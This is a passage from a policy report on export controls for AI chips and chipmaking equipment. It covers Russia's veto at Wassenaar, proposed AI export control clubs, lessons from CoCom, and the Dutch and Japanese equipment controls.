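The first plenary after the invasion was still fairly productive. Governments had submitted 105 proposals, and they agreed on the higher computer threshold and on new entries for supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion motors. Brockmann reported that proposals on quantum technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) remained under discussion. He thought these would need more time regardless of what happened in Ukraine.

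Russia then blocked several additions to the list. SIPRI's summary of its 2026 yearbook chapter, *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, says that a Russian veto prevented consensus and led a growing number of states and the EU to adopt the controls themselves. Members keep their discussions confidential, so outsiders have to infer which proposals Russia vetoed, mostly from what other governments did next. The available accounts point to three groups of items:

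- **Quantum technology.** The EU's 2025 list added quantum computers, along with cooling systems and electronic components that work at extremely low temperatures.
- **Chipmaking equipment.** WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) cites a European Parliament research briefing that describes the EU's additions as technologies Russia had blocked. They include machines for making and testing semiconductors.
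- **Advanced computing chips.** The EU added chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000, which it lists separately from items that the regimes have formally agreed, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026).

This evidence is enough to show that Russia blocked controls on AI-related hardware, but not to reconstruct each vote. The law firm Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) shows that the EU's 2025 update included chips and quantum computers alongside items that the regimes had approved, such as the Australia Group's peptide synthesizers. *Korea’s Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), from the South Korean law firm Yulchon, counts advanced computing chips among about 80 updates "adopted by the four multilateral export control regimes" that South Korea took into its law in September 2026. The EU's separate listing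 suggests that this is wrong, at least for the chips that the EU added.

Russia had an obvious reason to object, because after it invaded Ukraine, Western governments used the regimes' control lists to help decide which dual-use goods to withhold from it. A new entry could easily become another item Russia could not buy, so its veto may have had little to do with AI. A consensus rule lets a member block a proposal for any reason, including an unrelated dispute.

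Members have continued to agree on less contentious changes. In 2024 they adopted controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. They also clarified an entry on substrates, the base layers on which manufacturers build chips, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024). The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. It also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions no new control on AI chips, chipmaking equipment or quantum computers. Members were due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026, but no account of the outcome had appeared by 4 December.

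The chair issues the statements without needing every member's agreement, which avoids one source of deadlock. Brockmann and Héau report in *The multilateral export control regimes*, their review of 2023, that the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group required consensus for their public statements and failed to agree on one in either 2022 or 2023.

Admitting new members also requires consensus. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* reports that the European Commission said one participating country, which it did not name, had blocked Albania's accession. Neither Albania nor Montenegro was blocked in this way when it became an Australia Group adherent.

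### Wassenaar minus one

Some officials and researchers have proposed continuing the arrangement without Russia, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". American and EU officials discussed it in January 2024, and CSIS describes three forms it could take.

The first option is to expel Russia. The founding document has no procedure for this, and all decisions require consensus, so Russia would have to agree to its own removal. Russia is also unlikely to leave voluntarily, because membership gives it status and a veto over proposals that could harm its interests. Other members might side with Russia or refuse to set a precedent. In the 2023 CSIS commentary *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!*, William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the US Commerce Department, expected the result to be "minus three or four".

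The second option is for the other members to leave and found a new regime, which could have an expulsion clause or use majority voting instead of consensus. But many countries refer to Wassenaar's lists in their own laws, so dissolving it could disrupt controls on thousands of ordinary items to add a few new ones. European governments also worry that a smaller club would single out China and damage their trade with it. Wassenaar's promise not to target any state makes membership easier for them to defend.

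The third option is to leave the Arrangement in place and coordinate new controls outside it. In September 2024 the United States introduced a licence exception, which lets exporters ship items without applying for a licence to countries that adopt equivalent controls. It covers 24 technologies, including some for quantum computing and chipmaking. By then, eleven countries had adopted or announced similar controls, although not all qualified for every item. This approach rewards governments for adopting the same controls and needs no vote, but the United States decides whose controls are equivalent.

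Reinsch prefers "mini-regimes", each for one technology and limited to the countries that produce it. A smaller group should find it easier to agree, and a mini-regime for chipmaking equipment could include nearly all the important producers. He acknowledges that repairing Wassenaar would have advantages too, since it already has a secretariat and a working list. The case for a mini-regime is weaker for goods that many countries make, because it would either leave out important suppliers or grow until it had Wassenaar's problems.

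Supporters of the Arrangement point out that many states use its work. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel control similar items without being members. In *General Debate Statement*, Molnár (2026), the Arrangement's head of secretariat, called the lists "a public good" and said that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries. He was promoting his own organisation, but national laws do depend on the lists. If Western governments abandoned the Arrangement, they would still need somebody to update the entries on lasers, navigation equipment and machine tools, and remove the obsolete ones.

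Brockmann also objects that many critics judge the regimes by the wrong standard, because they want to use export controls to win a technological contest with a rival, while the regimes exist to limit the spread of weapons and preserve international stability. This is a fair defence of Wassenaar, whose members never agreed to keep computing power from China, but it does not help a government that wants to do so.

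Experts from the member states work out technical definitions in Wassenaar's meetings, so even if a proposal is blocked, governments that support it can copy the text into their own control lists. But members only have to report refusals for items on the common list. If France refuses to export a quantum computer under its national control, Wassenaar's rules do not require it to tell Japan, and Japan can approve the same sale without reporting it to anyone.

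## Published designs for an AI export control club

Five proposals written between 2022 and 2025 would create a new body to coordinate export controls outside the existing regimes. Two are mainly about AI, and the other three are about chips or advanced technology in general.

None of the five designs uses the Australia Group as its main model. They draw instead on CoCom, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The choice of model mostly reflects whether the design is meant to stop a particular rival or anyone who could misuse the technology.

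### A regime of technology-producing democracies

In May 2022 a former US assistant secretary for export administration and a researcher at Georgetown University proposed adding a fifth export control regime, made up of "techno-democracies", to the existing four. Russia had invaded Ukraine three months earlier, and the United States and its allies had just put matching controls on exports to Russia and Belarus. Allies had long told American officials that their own laws covered little beyond the regimes' lists, but by adopting the new controls they had shown that they could change those laws. The pair wanted to make this cooperation permanent before the urgency faded.

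They gave two reasons for a new body. Russia could block decisions in three of the four regimes, and it was chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime that year. The regimes' mandates also left out aims that the proposers thought export controls should serve. The new regime could adopt a control to pursue an old aim that Russia was obstructing, or to deal with one of four newer concerns:

- China's pursuit of dominance in key technologies, where it threatens national security
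- weak points in allied supply chains
- the use of commercial technology to abuse human rights
- Chinese and Russian policies of putting civilian technology to military use

This mandate is far wider than the Australia Group's. Besides listing goods, the regime could control sales to named buyers and for particular uses. The proposal calls for both Pacific and European allies but does not name the members, propose a decision rule, or specify which parts of CoCom to copy.

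They expected the regime to fail if it pursued all its aims at once. The willing allies would first write down what they had already agreed to do about Russia, then adopt a charter, then quickly agree on one new control. The most likely candidate was a common catch-all control on unlisted goods going to military users in countries under arms embargoes.

Members would remove most export control barriers to trade among themselves. The United States would also stop applying most of its export controls on foreign-made goods to exports from member countries, as it had already offered to do for states that matched its controls on Russia. A Japanese toolmaker, for example, would mostly have to follow only Japanese export rules instead of both Japanese and American ones. In return, each member would have to hire more technical staff, coordinate enforcement, and give its agencies the legal power to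 restrict exports to specific countries, including China. Most allies lacked that power outside their new controls on Russia, so their parliaments would first have to grant it.

### Starting with the producers

A small club should be easier to start. In CSIS's *Notes on Creating an Export Control Regime*, James Lewis draws on the founding of Wassenaar to recommend a club limited to states that make the technology and share political principles. The Missile Technology Control Regime began this way. Lewis thinks countries won't sign a binding agreement or give the United States a CoCom-style veto over their exports, but might accept common control lists and a political promise to follow them.

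Lewis argues that members need a shared problem, and that preserving America's technological lead isn't one. Many European and Asian governments also don't want to cut their economies off from China. He would base the case for a club on China's predatory trade practices, theft of intellectual property and coercion of other countries. These complaints may persuade more governments to meet, but they don't help officials decide which chip is too powerful to export. A club formed to answer unfair trade has no test comparable to the Australia Group's, whose members can ask whether a fermenter would help someone grow anthrax.

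Lewis also wants to move away from performance thresholds, which let exports below the limit continue, and to extend controls further into software and research. He does not say what would replace the thresholds.

Much of Lewis's advice is about diplomacy. He says the president should announce the plan, ideally at a G7 meeting, and publish a detailed proposal immediately afterwards. He wants the State Department to lead, because other governments have seen the Commerce Department as too close to business and do not fully share the Defense Department's views. He also says the United States should let other countries run the meetings, as in the Wassenaar talks, where a Dutch official chaired the plenary, a Norwegian chaired the group on guidelines and a German chaired the group on lists. He suggests offering intelligence cooperation and joint work on new technologies as inducements.

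CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Hideki Tomoshige, is narrower and targets China's high-end chip industry. They wrote it soon after the United States restricted chip and equipment exports to China in October 2022. Their regime would include Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, which have important chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar.

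Shivakumar and colleagues want a club to prevent foreign companies from undercutting American export controls. When China began Project 909, a programme to make its own chips, in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies sold it sensitive equipment while American officials were still discussing American companies' licence applications. Shivakumar and colleagues feared this would happen again, with foreign companies replacing American parts with their own to escape the new rules. The American equipment maker Applied Materials had already cut its sales forecast for one quarter by about $400 million.

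Members of the club that Shivakumar and colleagues propose would tell each other about exports in advance. Unlike the totals that Wassenaar members report afterward, advance notice could reveal a worrying sale in time to stop it. But it would also tell governments about orders that their own companies might want to win, and the proposal does not explain how members would protect that information. Shivakumar and colleagues suggest that members enforce the controls by working together on customs and end-user checks. They also expect American limits on the use of US software and tools to push companies in allied countries to comply.

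### Chips in return for safeguards

A club can also use access to chips as a reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under that treaty, a state may supply nuclear material to a country without nuclear weapons only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards there. The proposal would create an equivalent agency for AI, and only countries that met its safeguards could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips.

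To qualify, a country would have to regulate its most powerful AI models. It would require developers to notify the government before any training run above a set amount of computing, protect the model weights from theft, and let independent testers examine the model. Belfield starts the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which several governments were already using or considering, and expects it to rise.

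Suppose the United Arab Emirates wants to buy 100,000 chips. Under American export controls, approval depends on the US government's view of the buyer and the country. Under Belfield's agreement, the agency would assess the country's rules and how well it applied them, and all the suppliers would act on the result. A country that failed could improve its rules and apply again.

The penalty for breaking the rules would be the loss of future chips. Belfield thinks this would hurt because chips go out of date within a few years or even months, so a country can't stockpile its way out of trouble. He would introduce the enforcement system in stages:

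- **A registry.** Each advanced chip would have a unique identity, and companies would report every transfer. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
- **A chain of custody.** If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Inspectors would check a random sample, since anyone diverting enough chips for a large training run would probably leave traces.
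- **Features built into the chip.** A chip could show roughly where it was by answering a coded message, because a distant chip takes longer to reply. Other features could limit how many chips a user can link together, or slow a chip down unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

These hardware features need more work. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. They conclude that most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research before they can be used. The registry and the inspections could start much sooner.

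The nuclear precedent also has a weakness that matters for Belfield's plan, because suppliers can compete by asking for weaker safeguards. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, Ford (2022), a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, notes that the United States and Japan required their nuclear customers to accept the IAEA's stricter inspections, while China, Russia and South Korea did not. He says this turned irresponsibility into a selling point. The Nuclear Suppliers Group could not agree on a common rule because it needed consensus.

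Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control because the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, though analysts dispute how concentrated the supply is. His plan also assumes that the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers learned to train them with far less, or to spread the training across many sites.

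### A limit for every country

The most ambitious proposal, a "Compute Pause Button", would stop everyone from training AI models above a certain size. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* because they fear that very powerful AI could escape human control, whoever builds it.

Export controls are one part of the plan. A Global AI Oversight Council, meeting under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, would set technical thresholds for chips and maintain the control lists. It would also sort buyers into classes and help decide how many chips each could have. National agencies would issue the licences, as they do under Wassenaar, and governments would share information about refusals. Inspectors would visit large buyers, and companies that broke the rules could face fines or lose access to design software and other supplies.

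Al Ramiah and colleagues treat Wassenaar as only a starting point. They think states and companies would gain so much by breaking voluntary promises that the promises would collapse, so the regime would have to become binding. They also want quotas on advanced chip production, which they compare to American quotas on controlled drugs and OPEC's coordination of oil output. The Australia Group has never limited how much its members' own industries may make.

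The threshold would be hard to maintain. Wassenaar's computer threshold kept rising, but the pause threshold would have to fall, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise it based on tests of what new models can do. As the training limit fell, controls would cover smaller groups of chips, and more of their owners would be ordinary businesses.

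They say that they do not assume the political will exists. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls might help create the conditions for an agreement, since concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. But they also note that the United States might not need an agreement, at least in the short term, if strict export controls and good security preserved its lead. Export controls could therefore make a global deal easier to verify but less attractive to the United States, the country best placed to start one.

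### How the designs compare

| | Techno-democracies regime | Lewis | Shivakumar and colleagues | Belfield | Al Ramiah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | European and Pacific allies | A few states that make the technology | US allies and partners, including Taiwan, Singapore and Israel | The main chip suppliers, then importers that meet the safeguards | Potentially every state |
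| **Items** | Goods, software and technology, plus named buyers and uses | Common lists, with more software and research | High-end chips and what is needed to make them | The most advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Advanced AI chips, with quotas |
| **Decision rule** | Open | Political agreement, no US veto over exports | Open | Suppliers act on an agency's findings; voting rule open | A council sets the lists; voting rule open |
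| **Target** | Mainly China and Russia | China's conduct | China's high-end chip industry | Any country without safeguards | Anyone training above the limit |
| **Inducements** | Easier trade, fewer American rules | Intelligence cooperation, joint research | The same rules for competing companies | Access to chips | Protection from dangerous AI, limited access to chips |
| **Enforcement** | National agencies working together | National | Joint customs and end-user checks | Registry, audits, chip features, loss of supply | Licences, inspections, fines, loss of supplies |

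The row on decision rules has the fewest entries, although the consensus rule let Russia block decisions at Wassenaar. Most of the designs rely on choosing members who already agree with each other. That may work for the first control list, but members' interests can change, as Russia's did. None of the designs spells out a duty to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. The closest provision is advance notice of exports.

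### Containment and non-proliferation

The designs differ most in their purpose. A containment club tries to hold back a rival state. Its members share the technology with friendly states but withhold it from the rival, often even for civilian use, because a stronger economy can support a stronger army. A non-proliferation club tries to stop a dangerous capability from spreading to anyone who doesn't have it, and avoids restricting ordinary trade where it can.

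If a hospital in Shanghai ordered 1,000 AI chips to analyse medical scans, a containment club would probably refuse the sale, because the chips would add to China's computing power and the army might use them later. A non-proliferation club would approve the sale if the hospital could show what it was doing with the chips and keep them from other users.

The distinction affects who can join. Ford points out that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together during the Cold War. Each wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, because their spread would have weakened its own position and made an accidental war more likely. He thinks rivals still share some of this interest in stopping the spread of chemical and biological weapons, even though he suspects Russia and China of having them, so he still supports the Australia Group.

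Ford sees no such shared interest in advanced conventional technology. A government wants its friends to have it and its rivals to go without, so he thinks Wassenaar's basic assumptions no longer hold. He would keep the old regimes for dealing with countries such as North Korea and Iran, and add small "sub-regimes" of like-minded producers. For example, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Taiwan and Britain would form a group to control chip technology going to China.

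The target of a containment club can also change. CoCom treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union until 1972, when the United States began to court China as a partner against the Soviets. By 1983 CoCom had classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country" and relaxed its rules for China again, even though the machines it controlled were as useful to an army as before.

The techno-democracies regime and both CSIS designs are containment clubs, though Lewis would avoid presenting his as one. The Pause Button is a non-proliferation design that would also bind its own members. Belfield's plan mixes the two. Any country could join under its rules, but he expects the agency to start with American allies and leave China out. He would also build the agreement on export controls aimed at China, so Chinese officials might reasonably doubt that accepting any safeguards would be enough to regain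 access to the chips.

AI chips are hard to cover in a non-proliferation agreement because the same chip can analyse scans or train a weapons model. Rivals are more likely to agree to prevent the spread of a narrower capability, such as AI that helps people make biological weapons.

The Australia Group could address AI's role in chemical and biological weapons without also controlling chip exports. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025), a commentary in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, argues that AI could help novices and terrorist groups make these weapons. It recommends that the Group prioritize its existing discussions of AI instead of waiting for a disaster, as governments did before forming the Group in 1985.

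Most of the commentary is about what Australia should do at home, including mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, a system for reporting incidents and a review of the rules on DNA synthesis. It doesn't propose an entry for the control lists. The Group's members could easily agree on the aim because they already accept a ban on these weapons. They would still have to decide what to license, and The Strategist notes that anyone with an internet connection can already get open-weight models.

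### What CoCom suggests about containing China

CoCom is the longest trial of a containment club, and its record is mixed. In *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the political scientists Lind and Mastanduno compare CoCom with American efforts to keep advanced technology from China. They cite a historian of Soviet technology who judged that the embargo "probably" slowed Soviet military development. The official who ran export controls at the Pentagon estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was assessing his own programme, and the Soviet economy's inefficiency may explain more of the gap than CoCom does.

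Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom, all discouraging for a club aimed at China.

**Control lists grow.** CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members concentrated on goods of clear military importance. American officials later argued that knowing how to design and make products mattered more than the products themselves. By the end of the 1970s the Pentagon was drawing up a list of critical technologies in 15 broad areas, and in the 1980s it still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Politicians had little to gain by removing an item, since opponents could accuse them of helping the Soviet army.

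The American controls on China have grown in the same way, from particular companies to much of the advanced chip industry. An official who served under President Biden told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the controls narrow had been a daily fight against the Defense Department and other agencies. Governments can also loosen controls for reasons that have little to do with security. By August 2025 the Trump administration had lifted restrictions on chips and design software that it had imposed earlier that year, reportedly in exchange for China easing its own controls on critical minerals. An ally that had given up sales for security would have reason to resent such a deal.

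**Technology leaks.** By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had about 1,000 intelligence officers working to acquire foreign technology. The Pentagon calculated that their efforts had cut America's lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years in about a decade. CoCom's own members also sold restricted goods, legally and illegally. During the thaw of the 1970s, they asked for thousands of exceptions a year.

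In the best-known violation of CoCom's rules, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and a Norwegian company supplied equipment that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, but it reconsidered after learning that French companies were breaking the rules to sell similar ones. CoCom's members could not veto the sale because nobody reported it.

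The Soviet Union also struggled to use the technology it acquired, because Western equipment was out of date by the time Soviet engineers had copied it. Lind and Mastanduno argue that Chinese companies are much better at absorbing and improving on foreign technology, so each leak matters more.

Lind and Mastanduno expect the expanding controls to cause political crises between the United States and its allies, as export controls did during the Cold War. Frustrated with weak enforcement, the United States applied its own rules to companies in allied countries. Conditions were easier then, because the Soviet Union threatened Western Europe directly and played a small part in the world economy. China is a more distant threat to many American allies and a much more important customer.

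The proponents wrote before this comparison appeared, but their papers contain some answers to it. Belfield's proposal addresses the growth of control lists by covering only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors estimate at under 1% of all high-end chips. This is a good start, but CoCom's list was also fairly narrow once, and Belfield proposes no mechanism to keep his own from growing. The techno-democracies regime would be more exposed to this problem. Its proposers promised that it would not become a tool of trade protection but admitted that the line would be difficult to draw.

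The proposed answer to leaks is better monitoring than CoCom had. CoCom kept no registry of individual machines and could not check remotely where a milling machine was. Belfield also observes that smuggling is already a problem under the existing controls, so a club would not create it. In 2024 he judged that the amount smuggled was fairly small and that China was years or decades from making equivalent chips itself. Even if he was right, a club would be useful only for a limited time. Ford, who admires CoCom, agrees that its success may not be fully repeatable against a country as technologically advanced as China.

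For allies, proponents compare a club with the likely alternative, the United States acting alone. The techno-democracies proposal argues that American controls will come in some form because Congress wants them, and that companies will suffer more from blunt American rules than from rules their own governments helped to write. This is the proponents' most persuasive answer, since Lind and Mastanduno also blame many of CoCom's quarrels on Washington's attempts to apply its rules abroad. But relief from those rules attracts allies only while the United States is willing to enforce them against countries that stay out. Ford accepts this threat of enforcement as part of the system. He notes that fear of American sanctions helped to hold CoCom together, and says it may sometimes be necessary to penalise friends who supply the rival.

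## Chipmaking equipment: the Dutch and Japanese deal and parallel national lists

Within the AI supply chain, the United States and its allies have come closest to a common export control on chipmaking equipment. The United States acted alone when it restricted sales of this equipment to China in October 2022. According to CSIS, an American official told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time if other countries did not join. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan reportedly agreed to join. None of the three governments has published the deal, so outsiders have to infer its terms from the controls that followed.

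### The machines on each list

The Netherlands had restricted exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines since 2019, reportedly after American officials showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence about the dangers of selling them to China. A broader regulation, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), took effect on 1 September 2023. It lists six kinds of equipment, plus related software and technology. Three are machines that deposit thin layers on a wafer, the silicon disc on which manufacturers build chips. Two involve pellicles, the films that keep dust off the circuit pattern inside an EUV machine. The sixth is lithography equipment.

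The regulation covers all EUV machines. For machines that use deep ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength, it sets two tests. The first is the smallest feature the machine can print:

Smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength of the light ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. Immersion lithography increases it by putting water between the lens and the wafer. The most advanced deep ultraviolet machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Without water, their lenses reach an aperture of about 0.93, which gives a smallest feature of 52 nanometres. With water, they reach 1.35, which reduces the smallest feature to 36 nanometres. The regulation's limit is 45 nanometres, so it covers immersion machines but not dry ones.

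The second test is overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer. The 2023 list covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. In September 2024 the Netherlands added older models, with an overlay of up to 2.40 nanometres.

Japan's controls took effect on 23 July 2023 and covered 23 types of equipment. The International Energy Agency's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* (2024) lists eleven types for depositing layers, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection. Japan controlled a wider range of tools than the Netherlands did, which fits the two countries' industries, since Japanese companies sell equipment for most steps of chipmaking and Dutch companies specialise in a few.

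Neither country needed a new law. Japan used its foreign trade act of 1949, which allows controls for the sake of international peace and security. The Netherlands used Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights.

Neither list names China. The Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls the Dutch measure "country-neutral", and Japan's trade minister said he had no particular country in mind. Japan requires a licence for every destination but applies a simpler process to exports to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*.

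### What the deal left out

Kevin Wolf, the former US official who co-wrote the techno-democracies proposal, told the Senate in February 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China things their American competitors could not. CSIS quotes three gaps that he identified:

- **People.** American citizens need a licence to support advanced chip production in China. Dutch and Japanese citizens do not.
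- **Named companies.** The United States keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods. The deal did not commit the allies to anything similar.
- **Chinese toolmakers.** The American rules restrict goods that help China build its own chipmaking equipment. The deal had no such control.

The allies were also less strict in reviewing licence applications. American officials generally presume they will refuse a sale of controlled chips to China, so the licence requirement works almost as a ban. Reuters reported that Japan would not apply such a presumption to its equipment exports, and the Dutch assess applications case by case.

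Servicing may be the most valuable omission. Chipmaking machines need constant calibration and new parts, so ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron keep staff at customers' plants. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a 2026 analysis, reports that both companies can still service advanced tools in Chinese plants, while their American competitors cannot. CSIS mentions an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China, but if so, the servicing evidently continued.

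Japan also enforced its controls nine months after the United States did, and the Netherlands did so eleven months after. Both announced their plans in March 2023, well before the rules took effect, and Chinese companies used the time to stockpile. According to a Financial Times analysis that CSIS cites, their imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. A club that announced its controls months before members enforced them would encourage the same stockpiling.

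### Why allies don't have the American powers

Most allied export control systems grew out of the four regimes, which have no equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule. CSIS surveyed the laws of the EU, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and found that all six could require licenses for exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, but their other powers were much narrower.

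A country that cannot control foreign-made goods can lose control of its own companies' products. In 2019 Japan required individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals going to South Korea's chip industry. Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal but defeated the purpose of the control. An American company that did the same could still need a US licence under the foreign direct product rule.

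Controls on a whole country are also rare among allies. For years the United States barred sales of its best chips to Chinese military customers but let commercial companies in China buy them, and shell companies passed the chips on to the military. In October 2022 the United States switched to controls on all of China. Only Taiwan has even partly comparable controls. German officials told CSIS that they would have to use sanctions to restrict exports to one particular country, and EU sanctions need the agreement of every member state.

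On services, the United States and its allies differ mostly in how they interpret their rules. Both have controls on helping other countries make weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 American officials decided that supporting advanced chip production in China could count as such help, but the allies do not read their own rules this way.

Legal limits explain only part of the allies' caution. The Netherlands and Japan took months to use powers they already had. Germany could have restricted the optical parts that Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines, but it was reportedly reluctant when American officials asked it to in 2024. South Korea, by contrast, has a narrow export control law but has used an industrial secrets law to stop companies from transferring technology to China. An AI club could therefore ask for common lists straight away, but controls on named companies or services would require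 many members to change their laws or interpret them more broadly.

### Parallel lists

From 2024 more countries added similar items to their national lists without waiting for agreement at Wassenaar. In July, Germany added equipment for inspecting wafers and for dry etching, which removes material with gases. German officials told CSIS that they wanted to align with the American controls. Japan added scanning electron microscopes and technology for advanced transistors in September, and the Netherlands added items for quantum computing, chipmaking and industrial 3D printing in October. France, Spain and Italy also adopted national controls.

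The United States rewarded countries with equivalent controls through a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls, introduced in September 2024. It required a licence to export 24 technologies to nearly every destination, then waived the requirement for those countries. The exception applies to each item separately. If a country has matched the American entry for a quantum computer but not the one for an etching tool, American companies can send it the computer without applying for a licence, but not the tool.

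In December 2024 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more foreign chipmaking equipment but exempted countries whose controls it considered equivalent, including Japan and the Netherlands. It decided South Korea's controls did not qualify, so South Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip) came under American licensing even when shipped from South Korea.

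European governments then turned many of their national controls into a common EU list. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Netherlands to Introduce Supplemental Export Controls for Advanced Semiconductor Production Equipment* (June 2023) cited press reports that the Dutch had drafted their list with later EU adoption in mind. In a letter to parliament on the government's publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch minister was less sure that other countries would follow quickly, because few of them had such equipment. On 8 September 2025 the European Commission adopted the common list, which included items that Russia had blocked at Wassenaar. It took effect on 15 November.

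All 27 member states must now require licences for these goods. The Netherlands repealed its October 2024 regulation because the EU list covered everything in it, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). The newer immersion machines also moved to the EU list. The older immersion machines stayed on the Dutch list, as did various tools for depositing layers, cleaning wafers and finding defects, and upgrades that let a controlled lithography machine process at least 1% more wafers an hour. This difference between the lists matters little for lithography, since no other EU country makes immersion machines, but it could matter for tools that several countries make.

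Even with a common list, each EU government decides for itself which licences to issue, and CSIS points out that a government could approve every application it received.

### Who hears about a refusal

The EU already has a duty much like the Australia Group's no-undercut commitment. Under its dual-use regulation, a government that refuses a licence must notify the other member states, and they must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale. Moving an item from the Dutch list to the EU list therefore brings it under these rules. Coordination is weaker for items that remain on national lists. The EU publishes those lists, but CSIS finds that member states do not consult each other enough about them.

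The United States, Japan and the Netherlands have followed the Australia Group in adopting a common control list, but they have no published rule against undercutting one another's export refusals. The American licence exception depends on what a country has put on its control list, so a country can qualify without reporting any refusals. Officials may share refusals privately, perhaps under the unpublished 2023 deal, but exporters and parliaments cannot check.

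### An etching tool and an AI chip

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker orders an etching tool from an American company. The tool cuts fine patterns into the layers on a wafer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses an export licence because it has intelligence that the tool will go to a plant making advanced chips. The chipmaker then asks a Japanese company for an equivalent tool and says the plant makes older chips for cars.

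If the Japanese tool matches one of the three etching entries on Japan's list, the company needs a licence from the Japanese trade ministry, which considers the order on its merits. Nothing in the published rules requires BIS to tell Japan that it refused the same buyer, or requires Japan to ask. Japan could therefore approve the sale without knowing about the refusal, and the buyer would get a tool even though the American company had lost the order.

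Under the Australia Group's rules, Japan would learn of the refusal from a denial notification and would have to consult BIS before approving the sale. BIS could then explain its doubts about the plant.

The tool might also fall just outside Japan's three entries. The Japanese company would then need no licence unless the tool was going to a weapons programme or a military user. BIS could still have refused the American sale, because its end-use control covers unlisted goods going to advanced chip plants in China. The Australia Group's no-undercut commitment would not help, because it does not cover catch-all refusals. A club for chipmaking equipment would have to extend the commitment to refusals based on where a tool is going, and its members would first need the power to refuse on those grounds.

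Suppose the same buyer wants a top AI chip and BIS refuses Nvidia a licence. The buyer tries Nvidia's American rival AMD, then a server maker in Taiwan, then a distributor in Singapore. Each of these sellers also needs a BIS licence, because American companies design the chips, and the factories that make the chips use American equipment. BIS already knows about its own refusal, so no other government has to report anything. The buyer can still turn to smugglers, rented computing or Chinese chips, but a promise between allied licensing offices would do little about any of these.

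Denial notifications and the no-undercut commitment therefore matter most for equipment, where several governments license competing products. They would be most useful for etching, deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, and for immersion lithography, where ASML competes with Nikon of Japan. They matter less for EUV machines, because only ASML makes them and buyers have no other supplier if the Dutch government refuses a licence.

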